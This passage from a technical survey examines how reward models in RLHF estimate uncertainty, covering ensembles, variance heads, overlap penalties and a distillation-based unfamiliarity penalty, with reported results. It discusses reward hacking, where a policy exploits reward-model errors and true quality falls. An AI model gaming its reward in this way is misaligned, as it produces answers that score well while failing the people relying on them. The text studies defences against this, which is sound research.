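| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

When β is large, the result is close to the mean. As β shrinks, the exact formula approaches the lowest reward, −2, while the bell-curve version falls far below any member's reward. The paper still recommends the bell-curve version for small ensembles, because the detailed shape of the distribution can't be estimated from a few members. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members.

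If all ten members give a flawed answer a reward of 2, the formula returns 2 for every β, because it can only use disagreement between members. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* also stresses that the result is only as informative as the distribution behind it. The paper reports no experiments, so its contribution is to explain how to use an uncertainty estimate, not how to get a good one.

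### Ensembles that start from one model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether an ensemble provides a useful distribution. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random last layer, and trained all its parameters on people's comparisons of summaries. For each copy, they randomly dropped about half of the comparisons and doubled the weight of the rest.

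Gleave and Irving used the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label next, since the model should learn most from those it is most uncertain about. With a budget of 4,096 comparisons, choosing those on which the members disagreed most was no better than choosing at random. This could have happened because all the comparisons were about equally informative, so they ran a more direct test. They trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and compared the members' disagreement with the ensemble's actual error. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

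The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so they could indicate how often people would prefer one summary to another. But disagreement among its members was a poor guide to where the ensemble was wrong. The correlation between disagreement and error rose modestly with more members and with larger models. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. This is plausible, but they did not test an ensemble of separately pretrained models.

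Some ensembles share even more of their weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attaches ten reward heads to one copy of Gemma-2B, a small language model. Each head has 2,048 trainable weights (20,480 in total), enough for one weighted sum of the shared features. Sharing the model reduces storage from roughly 90 gigabytes for ten separate models to about 9.

Heads this simple can't differ much in meaningful ways. If the comparisons are numerous and varied enough, the usual loss has a single best weighted sum, and all ten heads will approach it. Any remaining differences depend on their starting weights, as in Young's linear ensembles. None of the heads can distinguish a flawed answer from a good one with the same features.

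### Reward models that output a spread

A reward model can instead output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained such a head on people's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. They compared two losses. One is the Gaussian loss used for variance heads. The other draws a random reward from the predicted bell curve and penalises its squared distance from the human rating R. The expected value of this second loss is

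(μ − R)² + σ²

The best standard deviation is therefore zero for every answer, regardless of what people thought of the answer. In practice, the standard deviation shrank to about 0.01. Lou and colleagues suggest that the remaining standard deviation reflects how familiar the model is with the answer, but the loss doesn't train it to do so.

The second loss nevertheless produced the more accurate reward model. On RewardBench, a test of whether a model prefers the better of two answers, it scored 89.9% with one base model, against 88.3% for an ordinary head and 87.6% for the Gaussian loss. With a stronger base model, the scores were 92.9%, 92.0% and 91.7%. The random draws seem to have helped training, much as some abstention outputs improved the classifiers they were attached to. The Gaussian loss, which gave a usable standard deviation, was slightly less accurate than an ordinary head.

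Lou and colleagues report much larger standard deviations for that version on unfamiliar inputs, but the evidence is thin. The unfamiliar examples they list are three multiplications, such as 233 × 6124. They chose familiar examples from the training set that had consistent ratings, on which a variance head should output a small value. The answers to all three multiplications are also correct, so a filter that removed them would discard good answers.

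The results from policy training are stronger. In one experiment, the policy generated several answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model ranked them to create pairs of better and worse answers for training. Training on all the pairs gave poor results and could make the policy worse. Training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty gave better results than using a reward model closely matched to the policy. In a second experiment, the policy trained directly on the rewards and beat its starting version in 60.2% of comparisons. Penalising answers with high uncertainty raised this share substantially.

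Filtering by uncertainty therefore helped under real optimisation. But Lou and colleagues did not compare it with keeping only the pairs whose two rewards differed most, which would use the reward model's ordinary scores. Those scores might have identified many of the same unreliable pairs.

Sun and colleagues' reward model also outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and it learns the standard deviation from comparisons alone. To predict which of two answers people prefer, it averages the usual preference probability over both answers' bell curves. Suppose the two means differ by 2. The probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer is 0.88 if the standard deviation of the difference is zero, and 0.78 if it is 2. Training therefore reduces the standard deviation when the label agrees with the means. It increases the standard deviation when the label disagrees, because this raises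 the probability of the observed label, from 0.12 to 0.22 in this example.

When the model fits the training data perfectly, every label agrees with the means, so training reduces every spread and the signal is again lost. A single pair of answers also cannot determine both the difference in means and the spread. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, the model can match this with a difference of 0.85 and no spread, or with a difference of about 1.4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the loss is the same. Comparisons with other answers may help to settle which is right.

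Sun and colleagues penalize an answer by how much its bell curve overlaps with those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than by its standard deviation. For two curves with standard deviations of 1, the overlap is exp(−d²/8), where d is the difference between their means. The overlap can be low for the answers that should cause concern. If most answers have a mean reward of 0, another answer with a mean of 0 has an overlap of 1 with them. A flawed answer with a mean of 6 would have an overlap of only 0.01, and so almost no penalty, unless its standard deviation were also large.

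The same problem affects the evidence about unfamiliar inputs. The average overlap was 0.031 on ordinary chat and between 0.046 and 0.065 on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. The model may have been less certain on these inputs than on ordinary chat, but the overlap also rises when the model gives all the answers similar rewards, even if each spread stays the same.

The penalty delayed reward hacking. Sun and colleagues trained one reward model on half of the comparisons and evaluated the policy with another, trained on the other half. When the policy was trained with a standard reward model, its evaluation score began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With the new model and its penalty, the score began to fall after about 3,000 steps and reached a higher peak. Without the penalty, the new model was only slightly better than the standard one, so the extra output itself contributed.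 The penalty did not prevent the eventual decline, and making it ten times as strong stopped the policy from learning properly. The evaluation model is also a learned reward model, so its scores may not reveal errors that both models share.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity directly with a version of random network distillation. They train a predictor to copy the reward model's internal features, instead of a random network's outputs, on typical answers from the language model. They then multiply the predictor's error on a new answer by a weight and subtract this penalty from the reward.

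They trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K problems, then generated up to 512 answers to each test problem and selected the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

| Problems | Reward only, best number of answers | Reward only, 512 answers | Penalty only, 512 answers | Both, 512 answers |
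|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

With the reward alone, accuracy fell as the number of answers grew, an example of reward hacking. The penalty prevented most of this fall on GSM8K and also helped on the two kinds of problem the predictor had not seen. On those two, the penalty worked better alone than with the reward model.

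The predictor learns which answers are typical, which an ordinary reward head does not show. With the penalty weight that worked best for the new method, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.0% when the predictor copied the reward model's features and 74.9% when it copied those of a fixed random network. Predictors that copied the features more accurately were no better at detecting bad answers, and larger predictors did slightly worse than smaller ones. As in random network distillation, a predictor that generalises too well also copies the features accurately on unusual answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from typical ones.

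Part of the gain may come from penalizing answers that ignore the prompt's instruction to put the final number after a special marker. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A short, correct answer with the marker rose from 976th to first. A line of code could check for the marker instead. The most typical answer may also be the one the model gives most often, so choosing the most common final number might work about as well without an extra network.

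Selecting from 512 answers is also an easier test than training a policy, because the language model stays fixed and cannot learn to produce answers that get a high reward and a low penalty. Training a policy against the combined score could lead it to exploit errors in the predictor as well as in the reward model. Yu and colleagues tested only selection. Sun and colleagues used their penalty during thousands of steps of policy training, and the penalty eventually failed.
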